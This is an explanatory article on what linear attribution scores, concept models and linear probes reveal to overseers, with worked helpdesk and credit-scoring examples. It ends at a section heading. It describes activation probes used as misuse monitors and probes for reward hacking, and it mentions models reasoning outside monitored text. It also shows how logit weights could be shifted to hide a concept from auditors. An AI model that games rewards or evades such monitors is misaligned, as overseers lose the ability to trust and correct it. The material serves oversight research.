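# What linear attribution scores can and cannot tell overseers about model decisions

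## Linear readouts, concept models and probes

Linear attribution explains one output of an AI system by splitting it into parts. It applies where some step of the computation is a weighted sum, meaning that the system multiplies each number in a list by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Each product counts as one item's share of the result, and software can list the products as reasons, largest first. Overseers read these lists. An overseer is anyone who has to judge a model's decisions, such as an auditor, an evaluator, a regulator, or the operator of a monitor.

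Weighted sums are common in AI, even in systems that are far from linear as a whole. Most language models and many image classifiers end in one. Researchers build models that first score a set of named concepts and then add up the scores, and developers attach small linear classifiers to large models to watch for misuse. The arithmetic is the same in each case and easy to check. It is harder to say what the resulting numbers measure, and statisticians have disagreed about this for ordinary regression since at least 1960.

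### The arithmetic

A neural network turns an input, such as an email or a photograph, into successive lists of numbers. Each number is an activation: the value that the network computes for one neuron, feature or concept on that particular input. Activations change from input to input. Weights stay put once training has ended. A linear step with activations $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ produces the score

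$$s = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_Ka_K$$

where $b$, the bias, is a constant that the step adds whatever the input. The product $w_k a_k$ is the contribution score of feature $k$ on this input. The score equals the sum of the contribution scores plus the bias, with nothing left over, so no approximation enters at this stage.

A hypothetical classifier checks messages at a company's IT helpdesk and flags those that might reveal login details. It has three concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and a bias of −1.0. On one message it computes the following.

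| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a password | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| routine wording | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| external recipient | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, the bias takes off 1.0, and the score is 0.5. If the classifier flags every message with a score above zero, it flags this one, and an overseer sees "mentions a password" at the head of the list. (The bias is bigger than two of the three contributions, but it belongs to no concept and so has no natural place in a list of reasons.)

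A score like this, before any conversion to a probability, is a logit. With a single output, the usual conversion is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns 0.5 into a probability of about 0.62. With several classes, each class has its own row of weights and so its own logit. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Contributions add up only on the logit scale. Adding 0.5 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, while adding 0.5 to a logit of 3 raises it from about 0.95 to 0.97.

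Language models also end in a linear readout. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) explains that the last step in a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, multiplies the final vector of activations by a matrix with one row for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each token's logit is therefore also a sum of contributions. Contributions can also be traced from earlier in the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron inside the model as a unit that adds its activation, times one fixed vector, to the running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap choose neurons partly by what those vectors contribute to the output, and use the chosen neurons to detect harmful text and to help auditors find hidden behaviours in altered models.

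None of these numbers is labeled. If position 2,041 in an activation vector has a large contribution, an overseer still needs someone to work out what that position represents.

### Concept models

A concept model is designed to compute an activation for each of a set of named, human-readable concepts and then predict from those activations alone. Researchers mostly call this a "concept bottleneck model", because everything the final step uses must first pass through the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 works on such models. In its account, an encoder, usually a deep network, turns the input into an internal representation; a concept layer turns that into concept activations; and a predictor, or head, turns those into the output. Linear heads are by far the most popular. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, but researchers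 have also applied the design to text, and Steerling-8B is a language model built along these lines.

One attraction is that a person can correct a model's mistake. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model shown a living room wrongly gives the concept "bed" an activation of 0.8 and outputs "bedroom". When a user sets the activation to 0.0, the output changes to "living room". Setting an activation by hand and observing the output is called an intervention.

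Concept models differ mainly in where the concepts come from. In the early versions, people labelled each training example with both the answer and the concepts. A photograph of a bird, for example, would be labelled with its species and with concepts such as "yellow belly" or "black crown". A builder can then train the encoder and head jointly, train the encoder first and fit the head to its outputs, or train the two independently, with the head learning from the correct concept labels. Joint training lets the two parts adapt to each other, which tends to improve accuracy but can also cause leakage, where a concept's activation carries information that the concept's name does not cover.

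Labels of this sort are expensive, and for most tasks nobody has made them. Post-hoc concept models get around this problem by starting from a network that is already trained. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes how to freeze the network, fit a light projection from its activations to a set of concepts, and then fit a new classifier, often a sparse linear layer followed by softmax, to the concept scores. The examples that define each concept may come from a different, richly annotated image collection, in which "stripes" may not look like the "stripes" in the images the model has to classify.

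Labels can also come from a vision-language model, which can judge how well an image matches a phrase. A language model proposes a vocabulary of concepts, and the vision-language model labels every training image with them, without human annotators. This keeps the labels on the right images, but the concept layer also learns the labeller's labelling patterns. If the labeller always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer will learn to do the same.

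Another approach starts with what a network has already learned and names it later. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) apply a sparse autoencoder to a trained image classifier. The autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the classifier's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 names each feature after comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that do not, then labels up to 1,000 images per concept. They train a new concept layer on those labels, and a sparse linear head uses its output to predict the class.

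De Santis and colleagues define a contribution as above, as a concept's value times its weight towards a class, and use it to measure how short an explanation can be. They ignore the signs, sort the contributions by size and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. For the helpdesk message, the sizes add up to 3.1 and the top two make up 2.6, or 84%, so it takes three. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, their model needed an average of five concepts per class at a setting where its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the network it came from.

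Because their accuracies differ by three points, the concept model and the original network must disagree on at least 3% of the images. The contributions account for the decisions people receive if an organisation puts the concept model into service. If it keeps the original network in service and uses the concept model only for explanations, the contributions come from a different model than the one making the decisions, and the two sometimes give different answers.

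### Linear probes

A linear probe is always in that second position. To make one, a researcher runs a trained model over labelled examples, records its activations at some layer, and fits a separate linear classifier or regression to predict the label from them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a basic version for text, which averages over the $n$ tokens of a prompt:

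$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of activations at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's vector of weights. The monitor adds a bias, applies the sigmoid and compares the result with a threshold; a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard. Because the formula sums over both tokens and activations, an overseer can split the score by either one, for example to see which words raised it. The method adds little computation, since the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

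A probe has the same formula as a concept model's head but plays a different role. The head is part of the computation that produces the decision, so changing one of its weights changes some decisions. A probe is a second model fitted to the monitored model, whose outputs stay the same if the probe is deleted. The probe's contribution scores account exactly for the probe's own score, but whether they reflect how the monitored model reached its output is a separate empirical question.

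A linear probe can miss information that a model uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear head in place of the usual linear one. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without letting it influence the model's training. On held-out problems, the model's own head reached about 95% accuracy and the probe about 20%. The model was using information in the hidden states that a weighted sum could not extract. In some runs the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, which suits linear readouts, and the probe worked too. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, because a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations.

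Suppose the helpdesk sum comes from a probe on a language model that drafts the replies, rather than from the classifier's own head. The 1.8 for "mentions a password" then explains why the alarm went off, but not why the language model wrote the draft. The explanation an overseer needs depends on the decision under review. If somebody complains that the system blocked a message, and the probe's score triggered the block, then the probe is the right thing to examine.

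### Where developers use them

By 2026, several developers had described probes in or near production. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe on the activations of Claude, the company's language model, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier combined with a probe. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

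Not all of these probes are linear from end to end. The best ones that Kramár and colleagues built by hand first pass the activations through a small nonlinear network, then weight the tokens by amounts that depend on the activations. Such a probe has no fixed list of weights on the original activations, so its score can't be simply split into contributions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber-misuse probe, built at the company Reflection AI, that is only partly linear. It scores every token by taking a weighted sum, adding a bias and applying a sigmoid. But the sum is over the state of a recurrent network that condenses the conversation so far, so each contribution belongs to a coordinate of that state and not to any word or named concept. The team integrated the probe into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for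 serving language models, and measured a 0.6% loss of output in SGLang with 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor for the probe.

Other work monitors the model's own conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score its work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only the text may catch less. This is a reason to expect more monitoring like Goodfire's at Anthropic.

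### What an overseer may want to know

People come to a list of contributions with different needs. The operator holding a flagged message wants to know what happened in this case. An auditor cares about a year of traffic, and the clerk whose message got stuck would like to know what to change. The same +1.8 beside "mentions a password" may look like an answer to any of these questions:

- What did the model compute here? The contribution scores settle this for the linear step. The product was 1.8, it was the largest of the three, and if the step is the model's own head, no later step overrides it.
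- What does the model rely on in general? This depends on how activations vary across messages as well as on the weights. Helpdesks deal with passwords all day. If nearly every message gets about 1.8 from this concept, it does little to separate the flagged messages from the rest, however large it looks on each one.
- What would change the output? Set "external recipient" to zero and the score drops to exactly 0, which is no longer above the threshold; set "mentions a password" to zero and it drops to −1.3. De Santis and colleagues give a case from skin images, where zeroing one wrongly detected concept turned a mistaken diagnosis of carcinoma into the correct class. Editing an activation is not the same as editing the message, though. A clerk who deletes the sentence about the password may also make the wording less routine.
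- What do the data say about the world? The weight of −1.0 on "routine wording" came out of a fit to past messages. It is no evidence that bland phrasing makes a message safe, and someone trying to steal a password has every reason to write blandly.
- Are the concept names accurate? An activation of 0.8 for "routine wording" might really follow the length of the message, or the presence of a standard signature. Good predictions are weak evidence here, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found that models with random projections in place of concepts can reach competitive accuracy. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no systematic way to check whether a concept model has learned its concepts as intended: the head is open to inspection, but the network that computes the concepts is not.

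## How units, zero points and comparison classes change a contribution score

The helpdesk classifier gives "mentions a password" a contribution of 1.8. To find out what that number depends on, a developer can change the weights, the bias or the scale of an activation so that every message still gets the same prediction, then recompute the contributions. If the contributions change, they depend partly on how the model was parameterised and shouldn't be read as facts about its behaviour alone.

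Changing units does not affect contribution scores, but moving the zero point does, as does adding the same weights to every class before a softmax or replacing the features with mixtures of themselves.

### Units

Suppose the developers change the scale for "mentions a password" from 0 to 1 to a scale from 0 to 100. The activation on the flagged message goes from 0.9 to 90. To keep the predictions the same, they divide the weight by 100, from 2.0 to 0.02, so the contribution is still 90 × 0.02 = 1.8. In general, $(w_k/c)(c\,a_k) = w_k a_k$ for any nonzero number $c$.

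The weight, meanwhile, has gone from the largest of the three to the smallest. Ranking raw weights is therefore of little use unless the activations share a meaningful scale. Activations inside neural networks can be rescaled in the same way. A neuron with the common ReLU function outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling that input therefore doubles the output, and halving the neuron's outgoing weights cancels the change.

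(All this applies to a finished model. During training, units can make a difference, because developers often penalise large weights. A concept on a 0-to-100 scale needs only a small weight and escapes most of the penalty, so two teams with the same data and different scales may end up with different models.)

### Zero points

If the developers replace the concept with its opposite, "no password mentioned", the new activation is one minus the old one, or 0.1 on the flagged message. The weight becomes −2.0, and the bias rises from −1.0 to 1.0 to compensate. Every message keeps its old score, and this one still gets −0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. But the concept's contribution changes from +1.8, the largest on the list, to −0.2, the smallest in magnitude, so it now looks like a slight reason against flagging.

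The minus sign is only a change of units and does no harm. The damage comes from the added 1, which moves the zero point. If a developer adds a constant $c$ to an activation and takes $w_k c$ off the bias, the score stays where it was:

$$w_k(a_k + c) + (b - w_k c) = w_k a_k + b$$

The contribution, however, changes by $w_k c$, and $c$ can be any number. So for a single input, we can give any concept with a nonzero weight any contribution we like by choosing $c$.

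Some activations have a natural zero, which is a reason not to choose such a constant. An activation of 0 for "external recipient" means that there is no external recipient, and a ReLU neuron at zero is off. Others have no natural zero. A concept layer that outputs logits, for instance, is at zero when it gives the concept a probability of one half. Even when zero is natural, a feature at zero can't receive credit or blame. If a message gets through because it doesn't mention a password, the raw list shows 0 for the password concept, even though its absence made the difference.

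Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that the problem extends beyond linear models. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a second network for the same images with pixel values between −1 and 0, adjusting only the first layer's biases so that both networks gave identical outputs. The gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, also matched, but multiplying them by the pixel values gave different results for the two networks. In a linear model, this product is the contribution score, because the gradient is the weight. They proposed that explanation methods should satisfy input invariance, which means responding to such transformations of the input only as far as the model does.

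They also tested integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. The explanations for the two networks agreed when the reference was a black image but differed when it was all zeros. Zero is black on the original scale and white on the shifted scale, so the all-zeros reference compares the digit with a black image in one network and with a white image in the other. Those two comparisons can reasonably give different answers, so the disagreement is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears. The mistake was specifying the reference as a number instead of a picture.

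The black reference also failed when the researchers added the image of a checkered box to every input, because a uniformly dark reference did not contain the added pattern. With gradient-times-input, they could choose the explanation in advance. They drew a cat and constructed an input shift that would make the drawing appear as the explanation of a digit.

### Choosing a reference

The usual repair is to subtract a reference value $r_k$ from each activation before multiplying. The result is the centred contribution, $w_k(a_k - r_k)$. If the developers move an activation's zero point, the reference moves by the same amount and the difference stays put. The bias drops out as well, and the centred contributions add up to the difference between this input's score and the score at the reference. (A raw contribution is a centred one whose reference is zero.)

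An average over many inputs is a common reference. Suppose the average activations across all helpdesk messages are 0.8 for "mentions a password", 0.2 for "routine wording" and 0.1 for "external recipient". The flagged message's centred contributions are then 0.2, −0.6 and 0.45. "Mentions a password" falls from first to last in absolute size because its activation for this message is only slightly above average.

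The total has also changed to only 0.05, the gap between this message's score and the average message's score of 0.45. Since 0.45 is above the threshold of zero, the classifier would also flag a message with average activations. The comparison shows what is unusual about this message, but it doesn't explain well why the classifier flagged it. A group of messages that the classifier lets through is a better reference for that. If unflagged messages just below the threshold have average activations of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, their average score is −0.05, and comparing this message with them gives a third list.

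| Concept | Against zero | Against all messages | Against messages just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a password | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| routine wording | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| external recipient | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| total | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The contributions rank differently by size in each column, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. Centring replaces an arbitrary zero point with a choice of comparison group, which someone can at least state and defend.

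Some concept models set the zero point implicitly. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier that standardises every concept before the linear head by subtracting the concept's average over the training images, $\mu_k$, and dividing by the standard deviation, $\sigma_k$. If the head's weight is $v_k$, the contribution is $v_k(a_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$. This equals $w_k(a_k - \mu_k)$, where $w_k = v_k/\sigma_k$ is the weight on the original scale. The standard deviation only changes the units, which cancel, so the result is a centred contribution with the training set as the reference group. A list from this model and a list from a concept model that does not standardise may both be labelled "contributions", though they measure different things. The averages also stay fixed after training, so if the images in service differ from the training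 images, contributions are measured against averages that no longer represent the images being classified.

When the model is linear and its features are independent, centred contributions also equal the values given by SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP, as described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), starts from the output expected before any features are known and ends at the actual output. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For the helpdesk message, the expected score starts at 0.45. Learning the password activation raises it to 0.65, learning about the routine wording lowers it to 0.05, and learning about the recipient brings it to the actual 0.5. These steps of 0.2, −0.6 and 0.45 are the centred contributions. Revealing the features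 in another order gives the same steps, because learning one activation doesn't change what to expect of the others. With correlated features the order matters, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can then give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

The starting point of 0.45 is an average over some set of messages, so SHAP needs a reference group just as hand-made centring does. Another approach is to use missing information as the reference. The language model Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so it sees masked positions throughout its training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this learned absence as the baseline when tracing an output to the tokens of the prompt. An artificial baseline, such as a blank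 image or a row of zeros, may be unlike anything the model has seen, in which case its output there means very little. Using masked positions avoids that problem, but one must still choose whether to compare a word with an unknown word or with the word people normally use in that place, because the two comparisons measure different things.

### The other classes

The helpdesk classifier has a single output, whose logit already compares two outcomes because it is the logarithm of the odds of flagging against not flagging. With several classes, the analyst can also choose which classes to compare.

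A second hypothetical model routes messages to the account team or the hardware team, using the concepts "login trouble" and "broken device". The weights on these concepts are 2 and 1 for the account team, and 1 and 2 for the hardware team. If a message activates both concepts at 1, both logits are 3 and both probabilities are 0.5. "Login trouble" contributes 2 to the account logit, while "broken device" contributes 1.

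Now subtract (2, 0) from both sets of weights. The account team's weights become (0, 1) and the hardware team's (−1, 2). Both logits are now 1 and the probabilities are still 0.5. On the account team's list, though, "login trouble" contributes nothing and "broken device" has moved to the top. The change makes no difference to the probabilities on any message, because softmax compares the logits with one another, and lowering all of them by the same amount $g$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor:

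$$\frac{e^{z_i - g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - g}} = \frac{e^{-g}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The amount $g$ can vary between inputs, as long as it is the same for every class. In the example, it is twice the activation of "login trouble".

The contrast score avoids the problem by measuring a feature's contribution to the difference between two logits, $(w_{ik} - w_{jk})\,a_k$. For the account team against the hardware team, the scores are (1, −1) both before and after the subtraction, because anything subtracted from both classes cancels. "Login trouble" favours the account team by the same amount as "broken device" favours the hardware team, which fits the even probabilities much better than either single-class list does. Subtracting a reference as well gives $(w_{ik} - w_{jk})(a_k - r_k)$, which doesn't depend on the zero point or on what the classes have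 in common.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that in deep networks, adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and training loss unchanged but can make each logit's gradient anything at all. They concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two training runs could accidentally produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a deliberate alteration to VGG19, a standard image classifier, that strongly distorts heatmaps computed from the logits but leaves those computed from the probabilities unchanged. Whatever class the altered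 model picks, its logit heatmap tends to highlight the same upper left corner. With a linear head, a developer could remove an embarrassing concept from a class's list by subtracting that class's weight for the concept from every class's weight for it. An auditor who checked only the predictions would not detect this, because they would stay the same.

Ordinary training narrows the freedom. With the usual loss and plain gradient descent, each training step changes a concept's weights by amounts that sum to zero across the classes, so the sum of those weights stays where the random starting weights put it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually moves this sum towards zero because the loss gradient doesn't change it. Statisticians sometimes require a zero sum by convention. For the router, this rule gives the account team (0.5, −0.5), which is half the contrast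 score, with the same ranking.

This agreement can fail with more than two classes. If we add a software team with weights (2, −2) to the router, the message's logits become 3, 3 and 0, and the software team gets a probability of about 2%. Subtracting the average weight of the three classes leaves the account team with (1/3, 2/3). "Broken device" is now the top reason on the list for choosing the account team, but relative to the hardware team, the only other likely choice, it lowers the account team's score by a full point. Adding the software team reversed the order of the list, even though the model gives that team little chance of being chosen.

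A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the usual way to make a head sparse, produces yet another list. Among all the versions of the router that give the same probabilities, this penalty is smallest when each concept's median weight across the classes is zero. The medians are 2 and 1, which are also the account team's weights, so subtracting them turns the team's list into (0, 0). A sum-to-zero rule does make lists reproducible, but it compares a class with the average of all classes, counting each class equally however implausible it is on this input. That comparison may suit somebody who wants to know what sets the account team apart in general, but it is the wrong one for a clerk who asks why the message didn't go to hardware.

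There is also a middle way, which is to average the contrasts with all the rivals and weight each by the rival's probability:

$$\sum_{j} p_j\,(w_{ik} - w_{jk})\,a_k$$

For the account team, this weighting gives about (0.49, −0.41), so the software team hardly matters. The weighted bracketed differences are the gradient of the class's log-probability. However, all the numbers shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain, which makes them hard to compare between inputs.

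Calling the logits of a normally trained network "meaningless" is probably too strong. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based and integration-based methods located the relevant parts of images better when they explained logits, while methods based on class activation maps did better with probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients look so orderly when they could be arbitrary, and hypothesised that a class's logit also reflects how typical the input is of that class. When they trained an 18-layer network on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 to strengthen this property, its gradients became more structured and more explanatory, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit's contributions partly describe what a class looks like, including features that may not distinguish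 it from similar classes.

School buses are a good illustration. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build an image classifier in which each logit is an exact sum of concept contributions, and in one example a concept for yellow accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The concepts are shared between classes, and there is one for wheels. Wheels are typical of school buses, but if they add just as much to the logit for "fire engine", they play no part in the choice between the two. The percentage itself needs care as well, because it depends on where the logit has its zero, and softmax leaves that open. (On the first helpdesk message, "mentions a password" would account for 360% of the logit of 0.5.)

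Making a language model's logits exact sums of contributions does not fix the zero point of those contributions. In Steerling-8B, an additive concept layer makes every token's logit an exact sum, but adding the same vector to every token's output weights would change the contributions without changing any probabilities. The difference between two tokens' contributions would stay the same, but someone has to choose which tokens to compare. When a model answers "yes", the obvious comparison is "no", though an evaluator worried about overconfidence might prefer "unsure".

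### Mixtures of features

Contributions also depend on the choice of features, and neither centring nor contrasts remove that dependence. For example, a lender's score might add one point for every thousand dollars of monthly income and subtract one for every thousand of monthly spending. An applicant who earns $5,000 a month and spends $4,000 then has contributions of +5 and −4. The lender could instead describe the same applicant by the sum of the two amounts, $9,000, and income minus spending, $1,000. Per thousand dollars, a weight of 0 on the sum and 1 on the difference reproduces the old score, and the contributions become 0 and +1. Every applicant's score is unchanged, but this applicant now has a single small contribution instead of two large, opposing ones.

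Geometrically, this is a change of axes, and the most extreme case is a rotation. Weights (3, 4) and activations (2, 1) give contributions of 6 and 4, for a total of 10. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the weight vector, the weights become (5, 0) and the activations become (2, −1). The first feature now contributes all 10 and the second contributes nothing. Any linear score has a set of axes on which a single feature appears to account for the whole score.

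An overseer therefore needs a reason to prefer the axes on the screen. In a concept model, the reason is that the axes have meaningful names. People understand income, spending and the difference between them, but not an arbitrary mixture of "routine wording" and "external recipient". Names narrow the choice but don't always settle it, as the lender's two descriptions show. For neurons, the reason is that the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the axes before that step would change the outputs, so those axes are part of the network's own computation. This is true of neurons like those Shone and Dunlap study, but not of the running total that a transformer's neurons add to. Engineers can rotate that total without changing the output if they fold the scaling in the normalisation steps into the matrices that read from it or write to it, then undo the rotation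 in every one of those matrices.

For a linear probe on the running total, a list of the top coordinates is therefore nearly useless, but a list of the top tokens is much more stable. The basic probe that Kramár and colleagues describe applies the same weights to every token's activations. A rotation leaves each token's share, $w^\top x_j/n$, unchanged, and moving the zero point adds the same amount to every share. An operator who asks which words raised the alarm's score therefore gets the same ranking whichever coordinates and zero point the engineers chose.

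Grouping features helps in a similar way. Income and spending together contribute 1 under either description, and changing the axes within the pair can't alter that total. Someone still has to choose the groups, and a large group can rank first merely because it has many members.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders routinely have to choose a reference group when they rank the reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A traditional scorecard assigns points to each factor and adds them to get the score, so a factor's contribution is its points.

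The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the rule, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. It may instead use the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either one. Both methods rank centred contributions, so the choice of units and zero points does not affect the result. For example, if a lender added ten points to everybody's payment history and raised the passing score by ten, neither method's list of reasons would change.

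The two groups can easily disagree, as in this invented case of an applicant who scores 90 where the passing score is 120.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those just passing | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 58 | 18 |
| use of available credit | 30 | 39 | 9 | 52 | 22 |
| length of credit history | 20 | 27 | 7 | 34 | 14 |

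The main reason for the denial is payment history if the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, but use of available credit if the comparison is with all applicants. The lender may list either reason first.

Recent changes to the rules have not removed this latitude. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21 according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The changes summarised on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page concern disparate-impact claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. The commentary on notices still contains both methods. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons.

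The reference matters just as much for lenders' newer models, which are often not linear. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) picks a reference point among the applications the model would accept and divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors, preferably on the log-odds scale. For a linear model, this reduces to centred contributions with one accepted profile as the reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) uses the same model to compare one simulated applicant with two groups of accepted applicants. The applicant has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributes most to the gap when the comparison group is a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit contributes most when the group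 is passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who use 27% of their credit on average.

An applicant can reasonably be compared with people who just passed or with the average of all applicants. People who just passed are close to the decision, and the gap to them is roughly what the applicant would have to make up. But if most of them have missed payments, the applicant's missed payments will look unremarkable, however many points they take off. The average of all applicants is less likely to hide such a shared problem, and it doesn't shift when the lender moves the passing score, but it includes many people who passed easily, whom the applicant never needed to match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons and finds that the legal setting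 justifies some of its choices and leaves others open. The paper argues that evaluators of such explanations must justify these choices by the explanation's purpose, because accuracy alone does not determine them.

The ranking also depends on how the lender divides its features. If the lender in the table splits payment history into three factors with a shortfall of 5 points each, payment history drops from the top of the first list to below the other two. Sudjianto and Burakov guard against one version of this by treating balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single block, since utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. The commentary's two methods use the lender's list of factors as it stands and include no rule for how finely to divide them.

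## Measuring importance across many cases when predictors are correlated

An auditor with a year of helpdesk traffic has thousands of contribution lists, one for each message, and wants a single ranking of the three concepts. There are several ways to produce one, and they give different results even with the same weights and activations. Psychologists faced this problem long before concept models existed, when they studied how clinicians weigh evidence.

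### Clinicians' cues

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) models a clinician's judgements with linear regression. The clinician judges a set of patients from profiles of test scores, symptoms or biographical facts coded as numbers, and a researcher fits a regression that predicts the judgements from these cues. If the predictions are nearly perfect, after allowing for the clinician's own inconsistency, a weighted sum describes the judgements well. Hoffman did not claim that clinicians compute this sum in their heads. Like a linear probe, the regression can be accurate without showing how the clinician reached a decision.

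To compare cues measured on different scales, Hoffman started from standardised coefficients, which measure each cue and the judgement in standard deviations. But when cues are correlated, the squares of these coefficients don't add up to the variance that the regression explains, so nobody can read them as shares of it. Hoffman therefore multiplied each standardised coefficient $\beta_k$ by the cue's correlation with the judgement, $r_k$, and divided by $R^2$, the fraction of the judgements' variance that the regression explains:

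$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\beta_k r_k}{R^2}$$

These shares always sum to one. They also handle a case that worried Hoffman. Suppose a clinician estimates a student's intelligence from a high-school rating and ignores the father's IQ, which is on the same page and correlates strongly with the rating. The father's IQ will also correlate with the estimates, but if that correlation comes entirely through the rating, the father's IQ has a coefficient of zero and therefore a share of zero.

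The method's drawback is that a share can be negative. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reports that Ward rejected the method in 1962 and Darlington in 1968, and that many later statisticians, including Grömping, have also rejected it because users expect shares of variance to be zero or more. Pratt defended the formula in 1987 with a set of axioms that only it satisfies, and it now usually goes by Pratt's name.

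### Effect, level and spread

Part of the disagreement is about what "important" means. According to Grömping, Achen distinguished three meanings in a 1982 book on regression. Theoretical importance is the effect of a one-unit change in the predictor, which is the raw weight. Level importance is the weight times the predictor's average, or how much the predictor adds to the average output. Dispersion importance is how much the predictor makes the output vary, which Achen measured with the standardised coefficient.

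Suppose the helpdesk classifier has the same average activations as before (0.8, 0.2 and 0.1), with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Concept | Weight | Weight × average | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a password | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| routine wording | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.30 |
| external recipient | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

"Mentions a password" has by far the largest weight and level, but "routine wording" has the largest effect on the spread of the scores. Almost every message mentions a password, so this concept does less to distinguish one message from another.

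The last two columns both summarise the lists the auditor already has. A concept's level importance is the average of its contribution scores, so an auditor who averages the lists gets the middle column. That column also has the zero-point problem. If the developers recode the first concept as "no password mentioned", its 1.6 becomes −0.4. The last column, the absolute value of weight times standard deviation, gives the typical size of the concept's centred contribution and depends on neither the units nor the zero point. Dividing this column by the standard deviation of the score gives standardised coefficients without changing the order of the concepts.

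Achen thought that people rarely wanted to know about dispersion, although most of them reported it. That may be true of a policy maker who wants to know what a change in taxes would do. But an auditor who asks why the classifier flags some messages and passes others is asking about dispersion, and level importance would mislead them.

### Putting weights on a common scale

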